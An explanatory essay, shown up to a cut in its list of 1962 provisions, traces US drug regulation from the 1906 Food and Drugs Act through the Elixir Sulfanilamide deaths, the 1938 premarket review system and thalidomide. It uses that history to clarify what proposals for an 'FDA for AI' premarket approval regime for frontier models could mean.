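# Drug disasters, FDA premarket approval and proposals for an FDA for AI

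## What premarket approval is and what the law was before 1938

Premarket approval bars a maker from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed the maker's evidence and approved the product. The United States requires it for new medicines through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and some people want it for artificial intelligence too. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future AI models should be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). "FDA for AI" is shorthand for any scheme that requires a developer to get a public body's approval before releasing an AI model or, in some versions, before training it.

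People cite drug history in debates about AI because, after each of two disasters, Congress required drug makers to prove more before selling a drug. In 1937 a medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and around 1960 thalidomide caused birth defects. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving the most capable AI models, opens with the 1937 deaths and compares the present state of AI in the United States to the calm before them.

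### The Food and Drugs Act of 1906

Before 1906 an American who bought a bad medicine had two main remedies, a lawsuit or a complaint to state officials. Neither worked well once factories sold to the whole country. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes how buyers came to depend on goods from other states, beyond the reach of their own courts and regulators, and on products too complex to judge by looking. Between 1879 and 1906, members of Congress introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills. Rival producers, consumer groups and federal officials each wanted a different law. In Law and Libecap's account, they formed a coalition that could pass one only in 1905–6, when magazine exposés and Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the meat-packing industry, stirred up the public. President Theodore Roosevelt signed the resulting bill on 30 June 1906.

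The U.S. Congress's *Pure food act* (1906), better known as the Food and Drugs Act, made it an offence to ship an adulterated or misbranded food or drug across state lines. It defined both terms narrowly. A drug sold under a name in the *United States Pharmacopoeia* or the *National Formulary*, the standard reference books of medicines, counted as adulterated if it failed the book's test for strength, quality or purity, unless the label plainly stated a different standard. Every drug also had to match the strength and purity its maker claimed, which was the only test for a new mixture that neither book listed.

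A drug counted as misbranded if it was passed off as another product, if its label made a false or misleading statement about the product or its ingredients, or if the label left out the quantity of certain substances, including alcohol, morphine, cocaine, heroin and chloroform. The Act allowed a company to sell a syrup containing heroin as long as the label gave the amount.

The Act classed a food as adulterated if it contained an added poisonous ingredient that might injure health. It had a similar clause for sweets but, oddly, none for drugs. Officials at the ports could turn away an imported drug that was "otherwise dangerous to the health of the people", but they had no similar power over dangerous drugs made in the United States. The lack of a poison clause for drugs is partly understandable, since many useful medicines are poisonous at the wrong dose, but the Act included no other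 safety requirement in its place.

Enforcement began only after a product had been shipped. Government chemists examined samples, and if they found a violation, the maker or dealer received notice and a hearing. The Secretary of Agriculture then passed the facts to a federal prosecutor, who had to win in court. A first conviction for interstate shipment carried a fine of up to $200, and a later one carried a fine of up to $300, a year in prison, or both. The government could also sue to seize goods that were in transit, or that had arrived but were still unsold or in their original packages. An owner who lost could post a bond and ask the court to return the goods.

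The Act was even weaker against false cures. According to *Part I* of the FDA's history of its own powers, the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims about what a drug could treat. Congress amended the Act the next year, but the new wording required the government to prove that the maker intended to defraud. A seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy therefore had a defence, and the government lost several cases against products the agency calls egregious. Seizures of adulterated and misbranded drugs still rose through the 1920s and 1930s.

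By the 1930s, FDA staff were collecting examples of harmful or worthless products that they could not keep off the market. The FDA's *Part II* lists some of them: Banbar, a worthless diabetes treatment; Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users; and Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that injured several women's eyes and permanently blinded at least one. A reporter named the collection "The American Chamber of Horrors". All of these products were legal, and the 1906 Act did not cover cosmetics such as Lash-Lure or medical devices at all.

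The Act did not require drug makers to find out whether a new drug was safe. Selling a toxic drug could ruin a firm's reputation, as Ballentine (1981) observed in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, but it was not illegal.

### The FDA in the 1930s

The agency that enforced this law was a small part of the Department of Agriculture. It began as the regulatory staff of the department's Bureau of Chemistry, became a separate body in 1927 and took the name Food and Drug Administration in 1930. Around that time it employed about 530 people, roughly 200 in Washington and the rest at branch stations around the country. In an appropriations law of June 1937, the U.S. Congress (1937) gave it $1,750,000 to enforce the Food and Drugs Act for the coming year, and gave the department's Bureau of Agricultural Economics more than three times as much. Drugs were only part of the agency's work, because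 it also enforced separate laws on tea, imported milk, insecticides, caustic poisons and turpentine.

According to Ballentine, the FDA's field force had 239 inspectors and chemists in 1937. They looked for bad products already on sale and had no clear legal right to inspect factories. Makers did not have to send them any evidence about a drug. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), a history in a medical journal, describes the FDA of this period as a "policing agency" concerned mainly with confiscating adulterated drugs, and dates its role in evaluating new drugs to the 1938 law.

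### The ladder of controls

Policing after sale and approval before it are two of several ways in which a government can control a product. From roughly the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. Liability after harm. The seller needs nobody's permission, and the courts become involved only when an injured person sues. The owner of a toaster that catches fire can sue the company that made it.

2. Registration. The firm tells the government that it exists and what it makes. A foreign food factory must register with the FDA before it exports to the United States. The FDA, in a guide for consumers, warns that registering a site does not amount to approval of the site or of anything made there.

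3. Notification. The firm tells the government about a particular product before selling it. A company with a dietary supplement that contains certain new ingredients must send the FDA safety information at least 75 days before the supplement goes on sale.

4. Voluntary review. The firm may ask officials to look at its evidence, or may decide not to. A food company that considers an ingredient "generally recognized as safe" can send the FDA its reasoning, but no law obliges it to. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 belongs on this rung, since the text quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

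5. A licence for the firm. The government judges the organisation, which can then carry on without asking about each piece of work. A clinic that offers mammograms must hold a certificate, from the FDA or from a state that the FDA has accepted as a certifier, and must display it where patients can see it. Nobody approves the individual scans.

6. Approval of each product. The government judges the product itself, and a firm with ten approved medicines must apply again for its eleventh. With rare exceptions, every new prescription drug goes through this.

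The order is only approximate. A compulsory notice can constrain a firm more than a voluntary review, and a drug company may have to both register its factories and get its drugs approved. Congress has also given a single agency, the FDA, different powers over different products. The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. Tongue depressors and elastic bandages need only meet general rules. Makers of dialysis equipment can usually get a "clearance" by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Mechanical heart valves need full approval. Cosmetics such as shampoo and make-up do not need approval, though most of the colourings in them do.

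"Regulating AI like drugs" could therefore mean several things. Even among the products the FDA oversees, approval is usually required in some categories and rarely in others.

### What sets approval apart

Approval differs from the lower rungs in two ways. The more basic difference is who carries the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing or unconvincing. Premarket approval moves that burden to the maker from the government, which carried it under the 1906 Act.

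The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a drug is safe. Under the 1906 rules, a company could keep selling a new, untested syrup because officials had no proof against it, whereas an approval rule would keep the syrup off the market until the company had shown it was safe.

The U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) built this reversal into its definition of a "new drug", which is broadly one that qualified experts do not generally recognise as safe for use under the conditions in its labelling. The special rules for new drugs therefore apply when experts do not generally agree that a drug is safe, even if officials have not shown that it is dangerous.

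The company bears a practical burden as well as a legal one. It pays for the laboratory, animal and human studies, and FDA experts evaluate the results. The agency generally does not run the tests itself. Approval means the agency judges that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, not that the drug is harmless. Hassett's "proven safe" standard is looser than the one drug makers meet, or possibly stricter, depending on how a regulator would weigh an AI model's benefits.

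The other distinguishing feature of premarket approval is that the product stays off the market until the maker has met the burden of proof. Under the 1906 Act, the first sign that a medicine was dangerous could be a patient's death, and officials then had to track down bottles already in people's homes. An approval rule requires testing for dangers before the first sale. The tests may still miss a danger, but they take place while the number of people exposed is small and known.

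Many rules have only one of these features, or have both in a weaker form. A company must submit information about a new infant formula to the FDA 90 days before selling it, and the agency reviews the submission and can object, but the company does not need formal approval. A company seeking clearance for a medical device does have to wait for the FDA's answer, but the test is whether the device resembles an older one. A new tobacco product also needs the FDA's authorisation, but the agency stresses that authorisation does not mean the product is safe, because the law sets a different standard for tobacco, based on the health of the population as a whole.

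For AI, *Certified Safe* uses a definition that keeps both features and also requires the regulator to base its decision on experiments performed on the product. The definition allows for approval before a firm develops a product, which goes further than a rule about sale. The proposal borrows more from the certification of aircraft designs than from drug law, although it introduces the subject with the drug disasters.

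### General-purpose models and frontier models

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify. The same model might draft a letter, write software and answer a question about a rash. *Certified Safe* uses the nearly equivalent term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of uses.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Most proposals for an FDA for AI focus on these models, but the models that qualify change quickly. In August 2024 *Certified Safe* gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1 as examples, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

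Drug approval depends on three assumptions that may or may not hold for such models. The first is that a maker can state a product's intended use, the purpose for which it offers the product, so that a regulator can judge whether the product is safe and effective (does what its label says) for that purpose. The second is that a trial can determine whether the product worked or did harm using an endpoint, an outcome that the investigators fix in advance, such as survival after a year. The third is that harm after sale will show up as adverse events, which are harmful occurrences following use that doctors, patients and companies can notice, count and report, whether or not the product caused them.

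## How the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths led to the 1938 drug law

In the mid-1930s doctors gained sulfanilamide, a drug that could cure streptococcal infections that had often been fatal. Akst, in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, traces it to the German pathologist Gerhard Domagk, who found in 1932 that a parent compound protected mice against certain bacteria. Nobody held a patent on sulfanilamide, so several American companies began making it, mostly as tablets, capsules or powder.

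Sulfanilamide's use grew faster than research on its side effects. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP) describes warnings in major medical journals and an FDA survey of sulfanilamide makers in the summer of 1937. The survey led to a draft plan for regulating the drug, but the plan had not taken effect when the deaths began. These concerns were about sulfanilamide itself, which did not cause the deaths.

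In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide as a liquid. Patients had to take large doses of unpleasant pills, and a liquid would be easier to give to children. The drug does not dissolve properly in water or alcohol, the usual bases for liquid medicines. Harold Watkins, the company's chief chemist and pharmacist, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical.

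Ballentine reports that the company's control laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and found it satisfactory. Nobody tested it for toxicity. In early September, about three months after the salesman's report, the company began sending out 633 shipments of raspberry-flavoured Elixir Sulfanilamide.

Diethylene glycol, the solvent in the elixir, destroys the kidneys. Studies in several medical journals had already linked it to kidney damage, and a few simple animal tests would have shown the danger. Many accounts call the solvent antifreeze. Massengill objected at the time that the writers were thinking of ethylene glycol, a related compound, and the FDA's history more carefully calls the solvent a chemical analogue of antifreeze.

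Patients could die from taking the product as directed. TIME's *Medicine*, a report from November 1937, reproduces the label's directions, which were to take two to three teaspoonfuls in water every four hours, then a smaller dose after the first day. According to *The Elixir Sulfanilamide-Massengill* (1937), an editorial in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, the liquid was about 72% diethylene glycol by volume. A patient who followed the label for 24 hours would have drunk 60 to 90 millilitres of elixir, including roughly 43 to 65 millilitres of the poison.

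### The search for the bottles

On 11 October 1937 the American Medical Association (AMA) heard from physicians in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide product had killed several patients. The association asked for samples and wired Massengill for the formula. The AMA's laboratory identified diethylene glycol as the toxic ingredient, and the association sent warnings through newspapers and radio.

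The FDA learned of the deaths three days after the AMA did, from a New York physician. An inspector from its Kansas City station confirmed that eight children and one adult had died. When inspectors reached the company's offices, they found that Massengill already knew and had sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors. The company had asked them to return the product but had not told them it was lethal. At the FDA's insistence, the company sent a second round of telegrams to warn them that the elixir might be "dangerous to life".

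Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then joined the search, with help from state and local health officials. They worked from shipping records and order slips, 20,000 of them in one establishment, and questioned the company's 200 salesmen. One salesman in Texas withheld his information until state authorities jailed him. Some druggists had sold the elixir without a prescription to people whose names they did not know. Prescription records in East St. Louis, Illinois, identified one patient only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old".

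A woman in the same city told an inspector she had destroyed her bottle, but she had thrown it out of a window into an alley. The inspector found it there unbroken, with enough left to kill a child. In South Carolina, a doctor said he had given the elixir to five people and none had died. Four of his patients had died. An inspector found one man's bottle on his grave, where the family had left it by custom.

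The agency rarely attempted anything like this. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the first version of the bill, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the agency tried to clear a product from the market completely only when the danger was imminent, and that such an effort was normally beyond its resources.

### Who identified the poison

The AMA laboratory identified the solvent. A picture caption in Akst's article credits FDA investigators, and some AI policy papers credit Frances Kelsey, who later became famous for her part in the thalidomide case. Kelsey was a graduate student in pharmacology at the University of Chicago in 1937, and she describes a much more modest role in recollections that the FDA published.

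By that account, the FDA lacked the scientific staff and laboratories to settle the question itself, so it called Eugene Geiling, the head of Kelsey's department, who had helped it before. Geiling worked closely with the AMA, set up toxicity studies on several species and made all his graduate students take part. "My particular task was to watch the rats," Kelsey recalled.

Doctors knew so little about sulfanilamide that they could not rule it out as the cause of the deaths, so the experiment tested the drug and its solvent, diethylene glycol, separately. One group of rats received sulfanilamide alone and another received diethylene glycol alone. Others received the commercial product, the flavourings, a harmless liquid, or a fresh laboratory-made mixture of the drug and the solvent. Each cage sat on a glass funnel that drained urine into a measuring cylinder. In every group that received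 diethylene glycol, the urine turned red, dwindled and stopped, and the rats soon died.

The Canadian editorial reports the same conclusion from studies on rats, rabbits and dogs: sulfanilamide had no appreciable part in the poisoning. It attributes the work to the AMA laboratory, while Kelsey describes the Chicago group's part. The two groups were collaborating, so it is hard to tell exactly who did what. Kelsey's memory was imperfect on small points (she recalled the flavouring as cherry), but neither account credits her with discovering the poison.

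Kelsey also described a Canadian case from about the time Massengill was preparing its elixir. A firm asked the country's food and drug authorities for permission to replace the alcohol in its vanilla extract with diethylene glycol, partly to avoid excise tax. Government pharmacologists replied that they knew nothing about the chemical's toxicity and wanted more information first. Then news of the American deaths arrived, and the firm withdrew its request. The firm had been made to wait because the officials would not assume the solvent was safe, even though they had not found it to be poisonous.

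### The numbers

The death toll varies by source and date. The Canadian editorial gives 71 reported deaths up to 6 November 1937, and Cavers, writing soon after the law passed, gives at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. The usual modern figure is 105, which Akst breaks down into 71 adults and 34 children. Junod (2018) gives 107. Any of these counts could be a little low, since some doctors hid deaths from the inspectors. According to AIHP, poisoning from the elixir put more than 300 people in hospital.

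Massengill made and distributed 240 gallons of the elixir. According to Ballentine, the searchers recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint, and patients drank the rest. All the deaths therefore came from 5 gallons and 7 pints, or about 22 litres, of which some 16 litres was diethylene glycol.

The recovery rate works out at just under 98%, slightly below the 99% that Junod reports. Junod also cites an estimate that the full 240 gallons could have killed more than 4,000 people. About 6 gallons killed 107 people, so at the same rate 240 gallons would have killed about 4,280. The estimate assumes that nobody would have noticed the pattern and stopped taking the medicine, so it is better read as an indication of scale than as a forecast.

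### The word "elixir"

Samuel Evans Massengill, the firm's owner, expressed regret but denied any responsibility, saying there was "no error in the manufacture of the product". This was true in a narrow sense, which is why the 1906 Act applied so poorly to the case. The bottles contained what the company had meant to put in them, so the elixir was not adulterated under the Act. The label did not mention the solvent, diethylene glycol, but the Act did not require it to.

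The FDA charged that the product was misbranded, because pharmacists used the word "elixir" for a medicine dissolved in alcohol and this one contained none. The government brought 25 seizures on that charge. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", Ballentine writes, officials would have had no charge to bring and no legal authority to ensure its recovery. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained at the time of having to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

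Junod mentions "a host of other labeling violations" behind the eventual fine, so the case may have depended less on one word than is usually said. Those violations were still faults in the label.

In October 1938 Massengill pleaded guilty to mislabelling in a federal court in eastern Tennessee. TIME's *Medicine* (1938) and Appalachian History's *A Deadly Mistake That Led to Safer Medicine* (2019) report a fine of $16,800, while Junod gives $26,000, the largest fine under the 1906 Act. Both figures may be right, since TIME covers only the Tennessee court and the larger sum could include penalties elsewhere. Victims' families had by then collected more than $150,000 from the company in civil suits, far more than either fine. Watkins had killed himself after learning of the deaths.

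### What the 1938 Act required

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Congress had been considering versions of it since 1933, and the deaths both helped to push it through and changed what was in it. Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier bills. Those bills would have let the FDA seize the elixir, whatever its name, as a drug that was dangerous when used as directed, and the final Act gave it that power too. But the FDA could use that power only once a product was being shipped. Congress added the duty to submit evidence before selling a new drug because of the elixir.

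That duty is in section 505, which barred anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines unless an application for it was "effective". The definition of a new drug depended on its composition, so a familiar ingredient in an untried solvent could qualify. The definition also covered a drug that experts had come to regard as safe through testing alone, without much ordinary use. Drugs already sold under the 1906 Act were exempt if their labels kept the same statements about how to use them.

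The applicant had to give the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department included the FDA:

1. full reports of the investigations made to show whether the drug was safe;
2. a full list of its components;
3. a full statement of its composition;
4. a full description of how and where the company made, processed and packed it, including its quality controls;
5. samples of the drug and its components, if the Secretary asked for them;
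6. specimens of the proposed labelling.

This file was the original new drug application. The U.S. Congress required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" rather than particular experiments, so the standard could rise as science improved. Kelsey recalled that in practice the file covered the drug's chemistry, the animal tests and the clinical studies.

The application's list of components would have mattered a great deal in the Massengill case, because officials would have learned from it that the elixir's solvent was diethylene glycol. Buyers of an elixir made in 1939 might still not have seen the solvent's name on the bottle. The new labelling rules required companies to name only a mixture's active ingredients and certain listed substances, which did not include diethylene glycol.

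Filing started a clock. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the Secretary had written to the applicant to postpone the date, and he could postpone it to no later than 180 days after filing. To stop a drug, he had to give the company notice and the chance of a hearing, and then issue an order of refusal before the effective date. He had to refuse if:

- the tests were inadequate;
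- the results showed that the drug was unsafe, or did not show that it was safe;
- the manufacturing methods could not preserve its identity, strength, quality and purity;
- he did not have enough information to decide whether it was safe.

The maker had to produce the evidence, and a gap in it was enough for the government to refuse the drug. But if the government did not object in time, the drug could go on sale. The FDA and many writers call the 1938 system "pre-market approval", although section 505 does not contain the word "approve". Strictly, Congress had created a compulsory waiting period during which the government could veto a drug.

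Congress considered a stricter bill than the one it enacted. Soon after the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland of New York, the main bill's sponsor, introduced a separate measure that barred the sale of any drug not generally recognised as safe unless the seller held a notice that the Secretary had found it "not unsafe for use". If the Secretary issued no notice, such a drug would have stayed off the market. The Senate passed the measure without debate in May 1938, but the version that became law came from Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky. Cavers calls Chapman's bill "similar, but more complete" and does not mention that the two differed in what happened if officials failed to act.

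The FDA later eased the pressure of the deadline. In *Durovic v. Richardson*, a lawsuit over one disputed application, the government argued that the review period began only when the agency accepted an application for filing. The court's opinion, on the legal website Justia, cites a 1954 regulation under which the FDA would not accept an application that was incomplete on its face, so such an application could not take effect by default.

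After notice and a hearing, the Secretary could also suspend an application already in effect if clinical experience or new tests showed the drug to be unsafe, or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. A company could challenge a refusal or suspension in federal district court, but the court had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. Anyone who shipped a new drug without an effective application risked a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, or three years and $10,000 for a repeat offence or an intent to defraud. Sellers could not say in labelling or advertising that an application was in effect, so they could not use the government's review as a selling point.

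This system would very probably have stopped the elixir if Massengill had obeyed it. The company had no safety investigations to report, and the Secretary could have refused an application without them on more than one ground. The default rule would have allowed the elixir onto the market only if officials had let the deadline pass without reading the file. Even then, Massengill would have had to wait 60 days, a long delay for a company that had gone from a salesman's suggestion to nationwide shipment in about three months.

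### What the Act left out

The Act did not require proof of effectiveness. Every ground for refusal in section 505 concerned safety or the quality of manufacture. In 1962, the U.S. Congress added "and effectiveness" to the definition of a new drug and a matching requirement to the application. Until then, the FDA could act against false claims on a label only after the drug was on sale, and it had to prove its case.

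Safety and effectiveness are hard to separate. Cavers discusses Banbar, the useless diabetes remedy from the FDA's "Chamber of Horrors", which was an extract of a harmless weed. A diabetic who took it instead of insulin would still die. On a plain reading of section 505, a company with a new product of this kind could have shown that the ingredients were harmless and waited 60 days to sell it.

Congress also said very little about testing on patients. A company has to try a drug on people before it can report how they respond, so the law had to allow unapproved drugs to be given to people for testing. The Act covered this in one sentence, which required the Secretary to write regulations exempting drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by experts with suitable training and experience. Section 505 itself did not require a company to test a drug on animals before giving it to people,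 or to tell the FDA that a trial was under way. It also did not require doctors to tell patients that a drug was experimental.

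## How thalidomide led to the 1962 drug law

The 1938 Act supervised drug testing only lightly and approved a drug by default if the FDA missed its deadline. Both features mattered in the case of thalidomide, a sedative that the German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling in the late 1950s. People took it to sleep, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. A fatal overdose seemed almost impossible, which set it apart from barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time. By 1960 West Germans were consuming a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

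In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati filed a new drug application to sell thalidomide in the United States as Kevadon. The company wanted the drug in shops by Christmas, its best season for sedatives. The application was one of the first two assignments given to Frances Kelsey, who had watched the rats in the elixir experiments and had joined the FDA as a medical reviewer on 1 August. In her recollections, published by the FDA, she says her supervisors gave it to a beginner because they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill.

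### What Kelsey found missing

Kelsey split the review with a chemist and a pharmacologist, and all three found problems. Lee Geismar, the chemist, could read German and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original studies. Merrell had also left out some of the chemistry, which made it hard to determine the drug's composition and strength, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Jiro Oyama, the pharmacologist, thought the animal work looked good but questioned how much of the drug the animals had absorbed. They had survived very large doses by mouth, but that would be weak evidence of safety if most of the drug never reached the blood.

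Kelsey reviewed the human studies. The file held about thirty doctors' reports, many of which she thought were closer to testimonials than science. Merrell's claims for the drug went well beyond these reports. In an interview for the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the FDA historian John Swann says the file also lacked data on long-term toxicity, an obvious gap for a pill that people might take every night. Kelsey consulted her husband Ellis, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, who called one section "an interesting collection of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon".

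On 10 November 1960, just before the 60 days ran out, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that the letter neither approved nor rejected the drug. It gave the FDA another 60 days. Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found more gaps, and Kelsey wrote again. She turned the application back four times in all.

Reviewers could not use this tactic freely. They had to list specific deficiencies, and Kelsey thought it unfair to hold back an objection for the next round. They also had to meet the deadline for each application, and they got a reminder on the 59th day. About a dozen medical officers, several of them half-time, reviewed all the new drug applications. Kelsey understood that the agency had once missed a deadline and that the drug was approved automatically as a result.

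### Nerve damage and the question about pregnancy

In late January or early February 1961, Kelsey found a letter from Dr. Leslie Florence in a late-arriving issue of the *British Medical Journal*. Some of Florence's patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for a long time. The damage was sometimes severe and possibly permanent. Kelsey did not expect such an effect from a simple sleeping pill, and the FDA asked Merrell for more proof of safety.

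Joseph Murray, the company's contact with the agency, had seen the same letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. In May 1961 Kelsey wrote to him that the burden of proving the drug safe "lies with the applicant" and complained that Merrell had not been forthright about the nerve damage. Murray told her superior, Ralph Smith, that he found her letter "somewhat libelous", but Smith backed her.

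The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. A few months of thalidomide could injure an adult, and a fetus might be exposed for as long as nine months. FDA doctors were already worried about fetuses and newborns, because their immature livers and kidneys cannot deal with drugs as an adult's can, and Kelsey had studied the effects of quinine on embryos. Merrell had tested the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to run a longer study and offered a warning on the label instead. Murray argued that so many people had used thalidomide that any problem would have shown up already.

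In September 1961 Merrell called its clinical investigators to a conference to help persuade the FDA. Kelsey found it an ordeal, but the criticism of the agency stopped when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy and nobody had the data to answer.

Kelsey did not foresee that thalidomide would cause babies to be born with missing limbs. She later described the FDA's objections as "really on theoretical grounds", since they rested largely on a lack of evidence that the drug was safe. Under the 1938 Act, that lack of evidence was enough to hold up the application.

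### Lenz's discovery

By 1961 doctors in several countries were seeing babies with phocomelia, a rare defect in which the long bones of the arms or legs are stunted or missing, so that a hand may grow directly from the shoulder. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, was looking for the cause. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* reports that a father told Lenz he suspected Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide, because he had read that it could damage nerves. Reports of the same side effect had led Kelsey to her question about pregnancy.

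Lenz sent questionnaires to the parents of affected children and to their doctors. About a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide, but half did when he asked about the drug by name, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Some women had not thought a mild sleeping pill worth mentioning. Lenz told Grünenthal on 15 November 1961 that he suspected the drug, and he announced his suspicion at a medical meeting on 20 November. The German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported it on 26 November, according to DW, and Grünenthal took the drug off the German market the next day. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently made the same connection.

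According to Kelsey, another German doctor, H. Weicker, came close to identifying the cause. He wrote to medical centres in the United States to ask whether they had seen more of these defects. Only one had, in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. But Weicker believed that thalidomide was on general sale in America, so he reasoned that it could not be the cause, or many American babies would have been affected too. The FDA had copies of a letter from the German manufacturer that gave this false impression.

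Murray telephoned the FDA with the news from Germany on 30 November. Merrell suspended its trials and sent a warning on 5 December to the doctors named in its application. It formally withdrew the application on 8 March 1962.

### Thalidomide in the United States

The FDA had assumed that Merrell was running an ordinary trial with thirty or forty doctors. In its withdrawal letter, Merrell mentioned a later, wider round of warnings, so officials suspected that the December letter had not reached everyone who had the drug. In early April Kelsey and a colleague visited Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had just spent six weeks examining affected children in Germany. Her photographs and case histories convinced them that the link was real. The FDA then asked Merrell for a complete list of doctors. It arrived on 25 April, almost five months after Murray's call,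 and contained more than 1,000 names.

Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Tantibanchachai reports that at least 207 of the patients were pregnant, while Swann, in the FDA interview, says more than 600 were. Neither number can be very reliable, because Merrell had told many of the doctors that they didn't need to bother much with records. In its instructions to salesmen, Merrell described thalidomide as virtually approved, and Kelsey concluded that much of the supposed research was a way to get doctors used to the product.

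*Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, explains that before 1962 a company could distribute investigational drugs freely to qualified investigators if it labelled them as investigational. Merrell may not have met that condition. Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a book on thalidomide in America, told NPR in *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* (2026) that the company handed out unlabelled doses. Many patients did not know that they were taking an experimental drug. The approval requirement kept thalidomide out of pharmacies, but far more Americans took it than had taken Massengill's elixir, which was sold openly.

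According to the FDA's accounts, 17 American babies had birth defects from thalidomide. About ten of their mothers had taken Merrell's tablets, and about seven had taken thalidomide from abroad. Hooper and Henderson, critics of the 1962 law writing for the Cato Institute, count 12 American victims but don't explain the difference.

Both figures are probably too low. Kelsey never claimed that the FDA had found every case. A doctor might have given tablets to a woman he never saw again, and the investigators could not count miscarriages and stillbirths. According to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*, Kelsey wrote an angry memo about a Cincinnati hospital that had reported five births with phocomelia and denied that thalidomide was responsible. Swann, now retired, told NPR in September 2026 that the true number was certainly above 17. Vanderbes estimates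 there could be about a hundred American survivors, and a group of them is asking Congress for official recognition and $150,000 each.

According to Tantibanchachai, thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. UChicago Medicine puts the number of affected births at roughly 8,000 and says another 5,000 to 7,000 babies may have died in the womb. The American toll was a small fraction of the worldwide toll, even if Vanderbes is right.

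### Kefauver's bill

The 1962 law began as an attack on drug prices. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. According to *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019), the hearings revealed that Upjohn sold its diabetes tablet Orinase for 14 cents when it cost one cent to make. The company's president testified that it had set the price based on the competition, including insulin. The hearings also revealed that several makers of broad-spectrum antibiotics had charged the same price, $5.10 for sixteen tablets, for almost a decade.

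Effectiveness came up incidentally, when a former drug company executive who was complaining to the subcommittee about misleading advertising added that some of the advertised products did not work. Swann says the remark attracted a great deal of attention.

In 1961, after 17 months of hearings, Kefauver introduced Senate Bill 1552. It would have given the company that invented a drug three years of exclusive sales, then required it to license the drug to competitors for a fee of 8%. A modified version of an existing drug would have needed to work better than the original to get a patent. The bill also required proof of effectiveness, simple generic names and truthful advertising.

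The industry told the public that the bill was an attack on free enterprise. The American Medical Association opposed it, arguing that only practising doctors, through wide use of a drug, could determine whether it worked. The *New England Journal of Medicine* supported most of the bill's principles but questioned the patent provisions. Kefauver refused to drop any of them, the Kennedy administration withdrew its support, and by the middle of 1962 the bill was at risk of failing.

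Taussig had told a House committee about thalidomide that spring, but only a couple of newspaper and wire reports followed. Kefauver's staff then learned of Kelsey's dealings with Merrell and leaked the story to the *Washington Post*. The paper ran it on the front page on 15 July 1962, under a headline about the FDA "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* notes that the article presented the affair as a European tragedy and an American triumph.

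Newspapers across the country picked up the story. President Kennedy warned Americans to check their medicine cabinets and gave Kelsey a medal on 7 August. Kefauver's revised bill included clauses that the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide disaster, according to the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

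Congress removed most of what Kefauver had originally wanted, including compulsory licences, other patent changes and most of the measures meant to lower prices. He still regarded the law as his "finest achievement" in consumer protection, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*.

### What Congress passed

The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) made five changes that matter most here:

1. Effectiveness. The government had to refuse a drug if there was "a lack of substantial evidence" that it would do what its label said. The Act defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including studies on patients, by qualified experts. The FDA also had to go back over the drugs that it had cleared for safety alone since 1938.

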